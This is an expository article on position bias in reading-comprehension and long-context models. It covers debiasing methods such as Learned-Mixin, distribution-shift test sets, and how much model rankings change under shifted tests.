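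The order of whole documents can also help or hinder. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) used questions that require facts from two to four documents, and mixed those documents with irrelevant ones. They arranged the relevant documents in the order of the reasoning or in reverse. In the earlier HotpotQA example, the document naming Honolulu as the capital of Hawaii would come before or after the one placing Laysan northwest of Honolulu.

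Document order made little consistent difference for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models without extra training on such questions. After training, all eight models scored higher with the documents in reasoning order than in reverse order, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. The training documents were in no particular order, so the models hadn't simply copied a pattern in the data.

This is probably because each word in these models can draw only on the words before it. If the Laysan document comes first, the model processes it without the information that Honolulu is the capital. BERT doesn't have this restriction. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the eight models and retrained them, the average advantage of reasoning order over reverse order fell from 4.3 points to 1.6.

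## Can a model be trained not to rely on position?

BERT stopped favoring the first sentence when about 70% of its training answers were in later sentences, but researchers don't always have that many such examples. Debiasing methods are meant to stop a model from relying on a known shortcut even when the shortcut works on every training question.

### Training alongside a biased model

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed first building a weak model that can use only the shortcut. The method then adds the weak model's log-probabilities to those of the main model and trains the main model to improve the combined prediction, while the weak model stays fixed. If the weak model already supplies what the shortcut can contribute, the main model gains little from learning it. At test time, the main model answers alone.

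Ko and colleagues applied this method to answer position. Their weak model never sees the words of a passage and knows only what share of the training answers lies in each sentence. They tried two ways of combining the models:

Bias Product: p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + log bᵢ)

Learned-Mixin: p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the main model's probability that the answer starts at word i, bᵢ is the weak model's, and p̂ᵢ is the combined probability used in training. The network calculates a separate positive weight g for each question. The same formulas apply to the end of the answer.

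Take a passage of two sentences:

> The mill opened in 1820. Fire closed it in 1851.

Suppose the question is "When did the mill open?" and the main model has learned to look for a year but can't yet choose between the two in the passage, giving each a probability of 0.5. When all training answers are in the first sentence, the weak model's share is 1 for that sentence and 0 for the second. Ko and colleagues' published formula uses these shares as the values of log bᵢ, although their logarithms are 0 and minus infinity.

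Bias Product therefore adds 1 to the score of "1820" and nothing to the score of "1851". This multiplies the odds of "1820" by e, or about 2.7, and raises its combined probability to 2.7/3.7 = 0.73. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT with Learned-Mixin, g averaged 7.42. That weight multiplies the odds by e^7.42, or about 1,700, and raises the combined probability to 0.9994.

Training raises the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 minus its combined probability. This difference is 0.5 without a weak model, 0.27 with Bias Product and 0.0006 with Learned-Mixin. With Bias Product, the main model can still noticeably lower its loss by learning to prefer the first sentence, whereas with Learned-Mixin it can do so only by choosing better among the words in that sentence. This probably explains why Learned-Mixin worked for BERT and Bias Product didn't.

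If this explanation is right, Learned-Mixin should have about the same effect as cutting each training passage after its first sentence. It did for two of the three models. On the whole development set, BERT's F1 was 81.64 with Learned-Mixin and 81.18 with cut passages, and BiDAF's was 62.84 with Learned-Mixin and 63.21 with cut passages. XLNet did worse with Learned-Mixin (79.16) than with cut passages (82.84).

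### Two models with the same in-distribution score

These are the F1 scores for BERT trained only on questions answered in the first sentence:

| Training method | First-sentence answers | Other answers | Whole development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Entropy regularization | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Bias Product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
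| Learned-Mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

On a test built like the training set, with every answer in the first sentence, BERT scores 85.81 without debiasing and 85.15 with Learned-Mixin, a difference equivalent to about 24 of the 3,637 questions. On questions whose answers come in later sentences, the same two models score 12.12 and 79.79. Someone who compared them only on the in-distribution test would miss this 68-point difference and choose the biased model by a small margin.

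Learned-Mixin lowered F1 on first-sentence answers more for XLNet and BiDAF than for BERT. XLNet lost 5.2 points (from 87.24 to 82.05) and BiDAF lost 6.1 (from 72.91 to 66.79). XLNet's exact match on these questions fell by 10.2 points, about twice as much as its F1, because many of its answers overlapped with the reference but had the wrong boundaries. On the other questions, F1 rose from 16.77 to 77.65 for XLNet and from 4.34 to 60.77 for BiDAF. Bias Product also helped XLNet much more than BERT on those questions, raising XLNet's score to 39.93. The size of the weight doesn't explain this difference.

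All three models still scored lower than they did after training on a random sample of the same size, by 3.4 points for BERT, 7.7 for BiDAF and 9.2 for XLNet. Simply shuffling the sentences of the training passages also gave slightly higher scores than Learned-Mixin for BERT and BiDAF, and a score 7 points higher for XLNet. Learned-Mixin has the advantage of leaving the passages intact, so a model can still learn to combine information from different sentences. Few SQuAD questions require this, so the advantage would barely affect the scores.

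### Weaker alternatives

Entropy regularization is the penalty described earlier that evens out how much of each word's identity BERT keeps at different positions. Random position numbers did better but lost 5 points on first-sentence answers. BERT has 512 numbered position vectors. For each input, Ko and colleagues drew 384 of the numbers at random, sorted them and assigned them to the words in order. The number for a given word position therefore varies only slightly between inputs. The 20th word, for example, usually gets a number within six of 27. The first sentence still has the lowest numbers, so a model can still recognize it.

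The researchers also tried a weak model that knows the share of answers at each word position instead of in each sentence. It left F1 on answers outside the first sentence below 14 with either formula. Answers within first sentences are spread over many word positions, so each position has a small share. For instance, adding a share of 0.04 to a word's score multiplies its odds by only 1.04.

Tran and Kretchmar removed most of the position information from the input instead. One model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "The game" with "Super Bowl 50". A second model answers the question from each sentence separately, and the method keeps the most confident answer. Averaged over their six models, the method raised F1 on answers outside the first sentence from 22.9 to 73.4, but lowered it on first-sentence answers from 91.1 to 81.2.

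For this to work, the second model also needed training on questions that the sentence doesn't answer. Without them, it often assigned high confidence to irrelevant sentences and reached only 50.8 on answers outside the first sentence. The method also has trouble when the evidence is split between sentences. One question asks how much it cost to build the stadium where Super Bowl 50 was played, but the sentence with the price doesn't mention the game.

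### Why the weight has to be learned

Clark and colleagues introduced the learned weight because Bias Product can overcorrect. They showed this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added one marker that usually indicated the correct label and a second that showed when the first was random. When the first marker was random, an unbiased model would give the label it indicated an average probability of 33%. The main model trained with Bias Product gave that label 22.5%, because it had learned to subtract the weak model's expected mistake. The one trained with Learned-Mixin gave it 34.5%, since the weight could drop to zero on these examples.

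The weight can also fall close to zero when it shouldn't. Clark and colleagues trained a version of BiDAF alongside a weak model that chooses the sentence most similar to the question, then tested the BiDAF model on Jia and Liang's AddSent passages, which contain distracting sentences. The weight fell to an average of 0.13, and F1 on AddSent was 42.25, compared with 42.54 without debiasing. Penalizing the weighted weak model's predictions for being spread out raised the average weight to 5.16 and F1 on AddSent to 51.84, but F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.61 to 75.94.

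They chose the strength of this penalty by its results on the test set, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data. They had little choice, since they had no separate development set with a similar shift, and tuning on an in-distribution set would have favored no debiasing. Ko and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference for answer position, where the weight was already large.

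### Later sentences and other datasets

Learned-Mixin also helped when all the training answers were in a later sentence, but it helped less as the answers became more spread out. BERT gained 37 points when the training answers were in the second sentence, 25 when they were in the third, 16 when they were in the fourth and 6 when they were in the fifth or later.

When BERT was trained on NewsQA examples whose answers were in the first sentence, Learned-Mixin raised its F1 from 27.99 to 44.50, still far below the 69.94 it reached with the larger, full training set. On Natural Questions, Learned-Mixin raised F1 from 56.79 to 72.83, compared with 78.79 for the full set.

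### A position-only model for distance

Shinoda and colleagues used the same two formulas to discourage reliance on the distance between the answer and the question's words. Their weak model, which they call the position-only model, is a second BERT whose input shows only whether each word of the passage also appears in the question. For the mill passage and its question, the input is 1 for "The" and "mill" and 0 for the other eight words. The position-only model can learn from such inputs how far answers tend to be from the question's words, but nothing about meaning.

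They compared it with hand-written rules, one for each training set. For the set where the answer is next to a question word, the rule gives equal probability to every word next to a question word. The table shows F1 with Learned-Mixin, as a simple average over the distance groups missing from training. As before, d is negative when the question word comes before the answer.

| Training questions | No debiasing | Hand-written rule | Position-only model |
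|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ −1 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| d = 1 or −1 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| d = 0 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| d ≥ 1 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 75.7 |

The first and last rows probably understate how well the rules work, because the published formulas favor the wrong side of the question word. When the training answers come after a question word, the formula favors words before it. The results suggest that the experiments used the formulas as published. With Bias Product, the rule for d ≤ −1 lowered F1 at d = 1 from 71.62 to 25.23, as one would expect if the main model had learned to counteract a bias towards answers on that side. In the two middle rows, where the side doesn't matter, the rule does better in one and the position-only model in the other.

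The position-only model has the practical advantage of needing no advance knowledge of how the training data are skewed. But it lowered F1 by about 1 to 5 points in all four sets at distances included in training.

### No gain on ordinary SQuAD

Learned-Mixin with the sentence shares left BERT's scores almost unchanged when BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where there was no visible bias to remove. This shows only that the method does little harm when it isn't needed.

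The position-only model didn't clearly help on the full training set either. F1 fell from 87.94 to 87.37 on questions that share a word with the passage and rose from 67.11 to 80.44 on those that share none. The second group has only 15 questions, so two more correct answers would produce the whole gain. Shinoda and colleagues call the result unreliable for this reason.

Mikula and colleagues tested Learned-Mixin on several shortcuts that BERT learns from ordinary SQuAD. On average it reduced reliance on them more than the other methods did, but not consistently, and it lowered F1 on three other datasets by an average of 5.3 points. The only method that reduced reliance on every targeted shortcut repeated the rarer kind of question until questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails were equally common. This lowered F1 on the other datasets by 0.45 points, but it requires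 counterexamples, and a training set with only first-sentence answers has none.

They also found that a higher score on another dataset doesn't show that a shortcut is gone, since different datasets can reward the same shortcut. A third method makes a model less confident on questions that a shortcut solves. When it targeted distance from the question's words, it raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but the model's reliance on that distance also rose by 1.1 points.

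### Shifting position numbers in language models

Newer work applies similar ideas to large language models, which must find evidence in much longer inputs. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) return to changing the position numbers. They split each training text at a random point, add a random amount to every position number after the split, and train the model to make the same predictions as it does with the ordinary numbers. The added amount can be as large as the text's length, so the numbers change far more than in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

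On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks, Llama-3-8B averaged 57.25 with 64,000-token inputs after ordinary long-text training and 69.29 with the new method. Training directly on the shifted numbers, without matching predictions, reached 67.47, so most of the gain came from the shift itself. The effect varied by task. The score rose from 31.0 to 82.6 on a task that requires finding one item among many similar ones, but fell from 70.4 to 43.9 on one that requires following a chain of variables.

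### Shuffling the documents

Another approach is to arrange the training data so that position carries no information, as random placement of distractors did for BiDAF. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, worked out when this happens for inputs with several documents, of which only one, the gold document, contains the answer. The best possible reader of the training data would score the document xⱼ in slot j as

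log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)] + a constant

where π(j) is the share of training examples with the gold document in slot j. F₁ is the probability of such a document being drawn as the gold document, and F₀ⱼ is its probability as a distractor in slot j. The first term plays the same role as the sentence shares in Ko and colleagues' weak model. Putting the gold document in a random slot makes this term equal for every slot, and shuffling the distractors does the same for F₀ⱼ.

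Placing the gold document at random isn't enough if the distractors stay in search-engine order, with the most similar first. Suppose 90% of gold documents contain the name in the question, but so do 50% of the distractors in the first slot and 10% of those in the last. The name is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to appear in a gold document as in a distractor in the first slot, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely in the last. A model trained on such data should learn to give more weight to a document with the name when it is in the last slot.

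Ma and colleagues tested this with Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, on inputs of 20 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the middle averaged over three positions:

| Training | Gold document first | Middle | Last | Lowest of five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| Reference answers, distractors in search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 |
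| Reference answers, distractors shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 62.2 |
| Model's own answers, distractors shuffled | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 58.4 |

With search order, the model lost 9.5 points when the gold document came first, as the formula predicts, while with shuffling it kept nearly all of its original accuracy there. The model in the last row was trained to reproduce the answer it gives when it sees the gold document alone. This raised accuracy overall, but the position gap, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, grew from 12.2 points to 15.5. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining slope to Vicuna's position encoding, which weakens with distance. For the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the same training halved the gap, from 8.2 points to 4.0.

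A model can also learn from its own answers at a favorable position. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* trains a model to give the same answer wherever the gold document appears as it gives when that document is in the best position. The 2025 paper reports that Llama-3-8B then averaged 56.7% over 20 positions, close to its 57.9% with the gold document in the best position. When Ma and colleagues adapted the method to Vicuna with a small training budget, average accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 57.4%.

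### Training answers that quote their evidence

In *LONGCRAFTER*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed what the training answers contain. They used the language model GLM-5 to produce 2,000 training examples in three steps. The model first assembled a long text from one or more documents, then picked out pieces of evidence and recorded how they depend on one another. Finally, it wrote a question that needs this evidence and an answer that quotes the relevant text at each step.

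The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on these examples and, for comparison, on 2,000 examples from each of four earlier datasets for long inputs: LongAlign, LongReward, LongMagpie and LongFaith. They then placed the gold document at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents, a test from *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), an earlier attempt to train language models to ignore position. Both models trained on LongCrafter found the gold document almost every time at all five positions. The models trained on the other datasets did worse as the gold document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for LLaMA trained on LongFaith and 40% for Qwen trained on LongReward.

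This test measures whether a model finds the right document. LongCrafter's training answers locate and quote evidence, which is a similar task, so some of the lead may come from familiarity. But the models trained on LongCrafter also answered questions better. Qwen averaged 45.15 and LLaMA 45.71 over three long-text benchmarks, compared with 39.35 and 40.41 for the best of the other datasets. Without the quotations in the training answers, the averages fell to 39.90 and 41.63. Yuan and colleagues report the effect of removing quotations only for the benchmarks, not for the five positions, so it is unclear how much the quotations help make the models less reliant on position.

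## Do shifted tests change which model looks better?

A shifted test can change both how good a model looks and which of two models looks better. If every model loses ten points, the original scores were too high but the ranking was right. The ranking can change when some models lose much more than others.

Ko and colleagues trained BERT on first-sentence answers with and without Learned-Mixin, a debiasing method. If a share p of the test answers is in the first sentence, the debiased model has an F1 of 79.79 + 5.36p, and the other has an F1 of 12.12 + 73.69p. The model without debiasing therefore looks better only when more than 99% of the test answers are in the first sentence. Ordinary models may differ much less than these two in how much they depend on position, so measuring how a shift affects their ranking requires experiments with many of them.

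### New questions for old models

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, with their original settings, on four new test sets.

The new passages came from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched their lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers almost the same instructions as in 2016. The last three sets therefore differ from SQuAD mainly in the source of the text. By contrast, NewsQA, for instance, differs from SQuAD both in its source and in how people wrote the questions.

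For a human baseline, the researchers practiced on 500 SQuAD questions and checked their answers, then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They reached an F1 of 95.1 on SQuAD, the same as XLNet, the best model.

| Source of the new passages | Questions | Average loss, models | Average loss, people | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
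| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1.36 |

The last two columns describe a straight line fitted to the models' scores on the original and new test sets. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, and the slope is the number of points gained on the new set for each point gained on the original.

Human scores fell about as much on the new Wikipedia set as on the Reddit and Amazon sets, so the reference answers in all three sets may be slightly harder to match. That can't explain why model scores fell 12.5 points more on Reddit than on the new Wikipedia set, and 15.9 points more on Amazon.

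Miller and colleagues tested several other explanations. They reweighted each model's SQuAD scores by answer type to match the mix of types on Reddit, which predicted only 2 to 3 points of the 14-point loss. Differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9 points, and differences in the reasoning required predicted almost none. They did not test answer position, so its contribution is unknown.

### Why the results support held-out testing

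Teams had been submitting models to the same hidden SQuAD test set for years. A team that keeps whichever version scores best may be selecting partly for luck on those particular questions, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. To separate it from other causes, the researchers divided the change in a model's error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the model's error on the original test set, and L_D is the error it would have on an unlimited supply of questions from the same source. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test. The first difference measures adaptive overfitting, the second measures the effect of changing the source, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new questions. For the new Wikipedia set, the third difference is typically within 0.6 points.

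Models' scores on new Wikipedia questions lay almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against their original scores. If substantial adaptive overfitting to the old test questions had contributed to recent models' lead, their scores on the new questions would have leveled off while their original scores kept rising. The same kind of plot can also expose misuse. In a plot of scores on SQuAD's development and test sets, three models fell well off the line, and all three had trained on the development set.

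The slope of 0.92 on the new Wikipedia set means better models tended to lose slightly more. One version of BiDAF lost 0.7 points and XLNet lost 2.7. A slightly lower ceiling on the new set is a more likely reason than overfitting, because people also lost 2.7 points.

Miller and colleagues concluded that held-out testing had worked surprisingly well, because models that scored higher on SQuAD's hidden test generally scored higher on new questions too. Gains on SQuAD came with larger gains on the new questions. On Amazon reviews, for example, BiDAF lost 21.0 points and the large version of BERT lost 11.9, so BERT's lead grew.

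This is stronger evidence for the models' ranking than for their scores. It doesn't show that the models had stopped using shortcuts, because a shortcut such as looking for the answer near words from the question probably helps on the new test sets too.

Some models did change rank. XLNet fell from first to fifth on Amazon reviews, while the variant XLNet-123 stayed second. On the New York Times set, XLNet lost nearly 10 points on F1 but about 40 on exact match, which means many of its answers must have overlapped with the reference without matching it. Another model, Jenga, dropped from 62nd to 71st on the new Wikipedia set, although its loss of 2.7 points was no larger than XLNet's.

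### Sixteen models and one added sentence

The ranking was much less stable when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages. A ReasoNet ensemble, which combines several trained copies of the model, had the highest F1 of their sixteen models on the unaltered passages, at 81.1, but scored 39.4 with the most damaging added sentence. A single copy of Mnemonic Reader moved from seventh place to first, even though its F1 fell from 78.5 to 46.6.

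Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader benefits from a layer that relates distant parts of the passage. This may help it find all the evidence for the correct answer and so assign that answer higher confidence than the false one.

Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how much the whole order changed. It compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

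Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and −1 when one reverses the other. The 16 models form 120 pairs. In the published table, 79 pairs keep their order under AddSent, 40 reverse and one becomes a tie, so τ = (79 − 40)/120, or about 0.33. AddSent uses the most damaging added sentence for each model. When the sentence is chosen at random instead, 33 pairs reverse and τ is 0.45.

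Part of this reordering comes from how close the models' original scores were. Thirteen of the sixteen models scored between 75.4 and 81.1. Among the 43 pairs no more than two points apart, 23 reversed, about as many as would be expected if the new order were random. Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, so some of these small original differences may have been due to chance. But 17 of the 77 pairs with larger gaps also reversed.

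AddSent also chooses the worst sentence separately for each model, so two models can be tested on different sentences. The widest gap it reversed was between the SEDT ensemble, which originally scored 80.1, and the DCR model, which scored 69.3. DCR led by 37.8 to 35.0 with the most damaging sentences, but SEDT led by 46.5 to 45.1 with random ones. Mnemonic Reader's lead over the ReasoNet ensemble is more convincing because it also appears with random sentences (56.0 against 49.8).

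### Why a targeted test reorders models more

Miller and colleagues also ran their models on AddSent. Across this larger collection, models that scored higher on SQuAD again tended to score higher on AddSent, but the linear fit was weaker than on any of the new test sets. R² was 0.73 with the most damaging sentence and 0.79 with a random one.

A model's score on a shifted test can be written as

s′ = a + b·s + e

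where s is its original score, a and b describe the common trend, and e is the model's own departure from it. Two models change places when the difference in e is large enough to outweigh b times their original difference. The AddSent trend had a slope of 1.51, so ReasoNet's original lead of 2.6 points over Mnemonic Reader should have grown to about 3.9. Instead, ReasoNet finished 7.2 points behind. The two models' departures from the trend therefore differed by about 11 points.

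Such departures are probably smaller on natural shifts because a new source of text changes many things at once, including vocabulary, style and subject. A model may do well with one change and badly with another, and the effects partly cancel. AddSent repeats the same kind of difficulty across passages, so one useful feature of a model can help it on much of the test.

The models on the SQuAD leaderboard had also learned from much the same training questions. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the trend holds for models that had not learned from those questions. They scored over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Models fully trained on SQuAD followed one trend, whatever their architecture. Models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt tended to score higher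 on the other datasets than SQuAD-trained models with the same SQuAD score.

The best model trained on SQuAD scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. SQuAD rankings were a good guide to performance on those datasets among trained models and among prompted models, but a poor guide when comparing the two groups. Some of the advantage from training on SQuAD seems to be specific to SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples for GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, the models' scores on other datasets fell relative to those predicted from their SQuAD scores. Two training methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference.

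In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead retrained 20 designs, including BiDAF and BERT, on every benchmark. τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 across six benchmarks with questions written by people, and was 0.87 between SQuAD and NewsQA. These results support choosing a design by its SQuAD score. They don't show that a model trained on SQuAD will keep its rank on NewsQA, because retraining lets each model learn the new dataset's answer positions and other patterns.

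### Passages from Wikipedia's revision history

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced benchmark passages with other versions from Wikipedia's revision history, so the changes came from real people's edits and weren't designed to mislead a model. They used nine datasets and 42 models, including GPT-4o.

The researchers compared each revision of an article with the one before it and collected paragraphs that had changed, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters. When a benchmark passage was identical to the earlier version of a paragraph, they replaced it with the edited version. If a passage matched several times, they picked one match at random. They kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the new text.

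The effect was small on SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0. Sixteen BERT-type models lost between 0.2% and 1.5% of their F1. Most of the larger language models changed by similar amounts, and two improved slightly on one of the datasets. Falcon-7B was the exception, losing 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

Edits did more harm when they changed the sentence containing the answer. They left that sentence unchanged in 71.5% of the answerable questions that all the BERT-type models still got right, but in 34.5% of those that at least one model now got wrong.

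An edit elsewhere in the passage can also add a natural distractor. One SQuAD question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago (Jon Corzine). A later version of the passage lists more alumni, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B changed their answers from Corzine to him.

To make a harder test, the researchers kept only questions where an edit had caused at least one BERT-type model to fail. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. They scored large language models on these sets by whether the response contained a reference answer. The models lost 6.4% to 16.7% of their score on the SQuAD 1.1 set and 4.4% to 28.3% on the SQuAD 2.0 set. GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 85.9 on the SQuAD 1.1 set, or 17 fewer correct answers.

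These losses don't estimate the effect of a typical edit, because the researchers selected questions that edits made difficult. For each pair of versions, they also chose which one to call the original so that more failures fell on the other. Some edits also spoiled the question. When people checked 210 examples that had misled BERT-type models on SQuAD 2.0, they could find the correct answer in only 86%.

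Larger models' scores did not consistently fall less on the shifted tests. On the 234 questions, the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 24, 16 and 25 correct answers. Falcon-40B lost a larger share of its score than Falcon-7B on the first set (9.8% against 6.4%) but a much smaller share on the second (4.7% against 28.3%).

The ranking of the language models hardly changed, even on these selected questions. Kendall's τ, calculated from the published scores of 22 models, is 0.87 on the first set and 0.92 on the second. On the first set, only 13 of 231 pairs of models reversed order, and nine of those pairs were no more than two points apart. The models' original scores ranged from 51 to 93, so their order was easier to preserve than that of Jia and Liang's closely matched models.

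On the other seven datasets, Wu and colleagues tested 13 language models and found larger average losses:

| Dataset | Average loss (% of original score) |
|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.9 |
| HotpotQA | 4.7 |
| TyDi QA | 8.6 |
| AdversarialQA (three sets) | 11.0, 12.7 and 11.1 |
| DROP | 22.2 |

DROP questions often require arithmetic with numbers in the passage. Editing one of those numbers can make the reference answer wrong, so some of the 22.2% may not be due to model errors.

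### Questions selected by one model's mistakes

The same researchers had already built a test by paraphrasing SQuAD passages, translating them into another language and back (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2023, *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*). RoBERTa's loss ranged from 1.6% of its F1 with Spanish to 20.1% with Hindi.

They then kept questions that RoBERTa answered correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the paraphrase. In a sample of 247, a person could still answer only 53 correctly. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to find more such questions in the rest of the material, although only 69% of its selections were right in a trial. The final test had 158 questions.

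| Model | F1, original passages | F1, paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 100 | 14.9 |
| DeBERTa large | 93.6 | 49.7 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 92.6 | 54.2 |
| SpanBERT large | 84.7 | 42.6 |
| BERT large | 81.7 | 40.7 |
| DistilBERT base | 73.5 | 39.1 |

RoBERTa fell from first place to last because the researchers had chosen questions that it got right before the change and wrong after it. The other five models kept their order, except that ALBERT overtook DeBERTa. These five models' losses of 42% to 50% are also hard to interpret, because many of the paraphrases may no longer have supported the answer.

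The ReCoRD benchmark shows a similar effect on a larger scale. It excludes every question that SAN, a strong model of the time, answered correctly. Liu and colleagues found that ReCoRD and SQuAD ranked designs similarly if they were better than SAN, but not if they were weaker. A test built from one model's failures can therefore be useful for comparing stronger models, but it is unfair to that model and unreliable for weaker ones.

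### Stable rankings with unstable near ties

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to reword each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including RACE, in five ways. Here too, the accuracy of the 34 language models tested fell significantly, while their ranking stayed relatively stable. Their average accuracy ranged from 87% down to 24%, about the level of guessing, so most of the models were far apart.

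Closely matched models can often switch places even when the overall rank correlation is high. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed which questions made up five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With half of the questions retained, τ between the old and new rankings was 0.90 to 0.95. But among pairs of models from different developers that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark, 31% to 47% reversed order, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which had the highest rate, a lead of under one point predicted which model would be ahead on the new selection of questions little better than chance.

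## Does the place of the evidence still matter to large language models?

Most models in the older experiments trained on questions from the benchmark, so researchers could compare a model's errors with the answer positions in its training data. Large language models usually answer benchmark questions without such training. They learn from very large collections of text, and nobody has counted where the answers lie in them, so if a model favors one part of its input, researchers can't attribute this to a known skew in the training data.

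Researchers now usually test the effect of position by moving a whole document within a long input, instead of a sentence within a passage. This leaves the links between neighboring sentences intact. They also have to allow for what a model learned in training. A model may correctly name Wilhelm Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics without using the input, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it found the right document.

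### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, designed the test that much later work follows. They took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions with answers in a Wikipedia paragraph, and mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. A search system chose these as the most relevant passages without the answer. For a question about the Nobel Prize, for example, they included a passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer, a later laureate. The researchers varied the answer paragraph's position in the input and counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer.

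They also measured accuracy with no documents and with the gold document alone:

| Model | No documents (%) | Gold document only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 32.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 27.8 |

Accuracy was generally highest when the gold document came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the gold document's position. The model scored 56.1% with no documents and 32 points higher with only the gold document. With 20 or 30 documents, its accuracy fell below 56.1% when the gold document was in the worst position.

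Several checks ruled out simple explanations. The distractors had been sorted by relevance, but shuffling them and telling the models that the order was random gave the same trends. Models without instruction tuning also had a U-shaped performance curve. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer context windows did no better than the standard versions on inputs that fit both.

The same weakness appeared in a task that involved almost no language. Liu and colleagues showed the models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, then gave them one identifier and asked for its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle. Part of the problem for these two models was therefore finding the text rather than understanding it.

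Encoder-decoder models, in which each input word can draw on the words before and after it, had fairly even accuracy wherever the evidence appeared, as long as the input was no longer than those in their training. On longer inputs, their accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve.

### Smaller gaps in newer models

In October 2026, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reported results for the same arrangement with eight much newer models. Each input had 20 documents, with the gold document in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. There were 500 questions in each of four languages, and the score was exact match. The table gives the position gap (best position minus worst) when the models answered without extended reasoning:

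| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
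| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

No model came close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20-point loss. Most still did somewhat better with the gold document at either end than in the middle, though gaps of two or three points on 500 questions can arise by chance.

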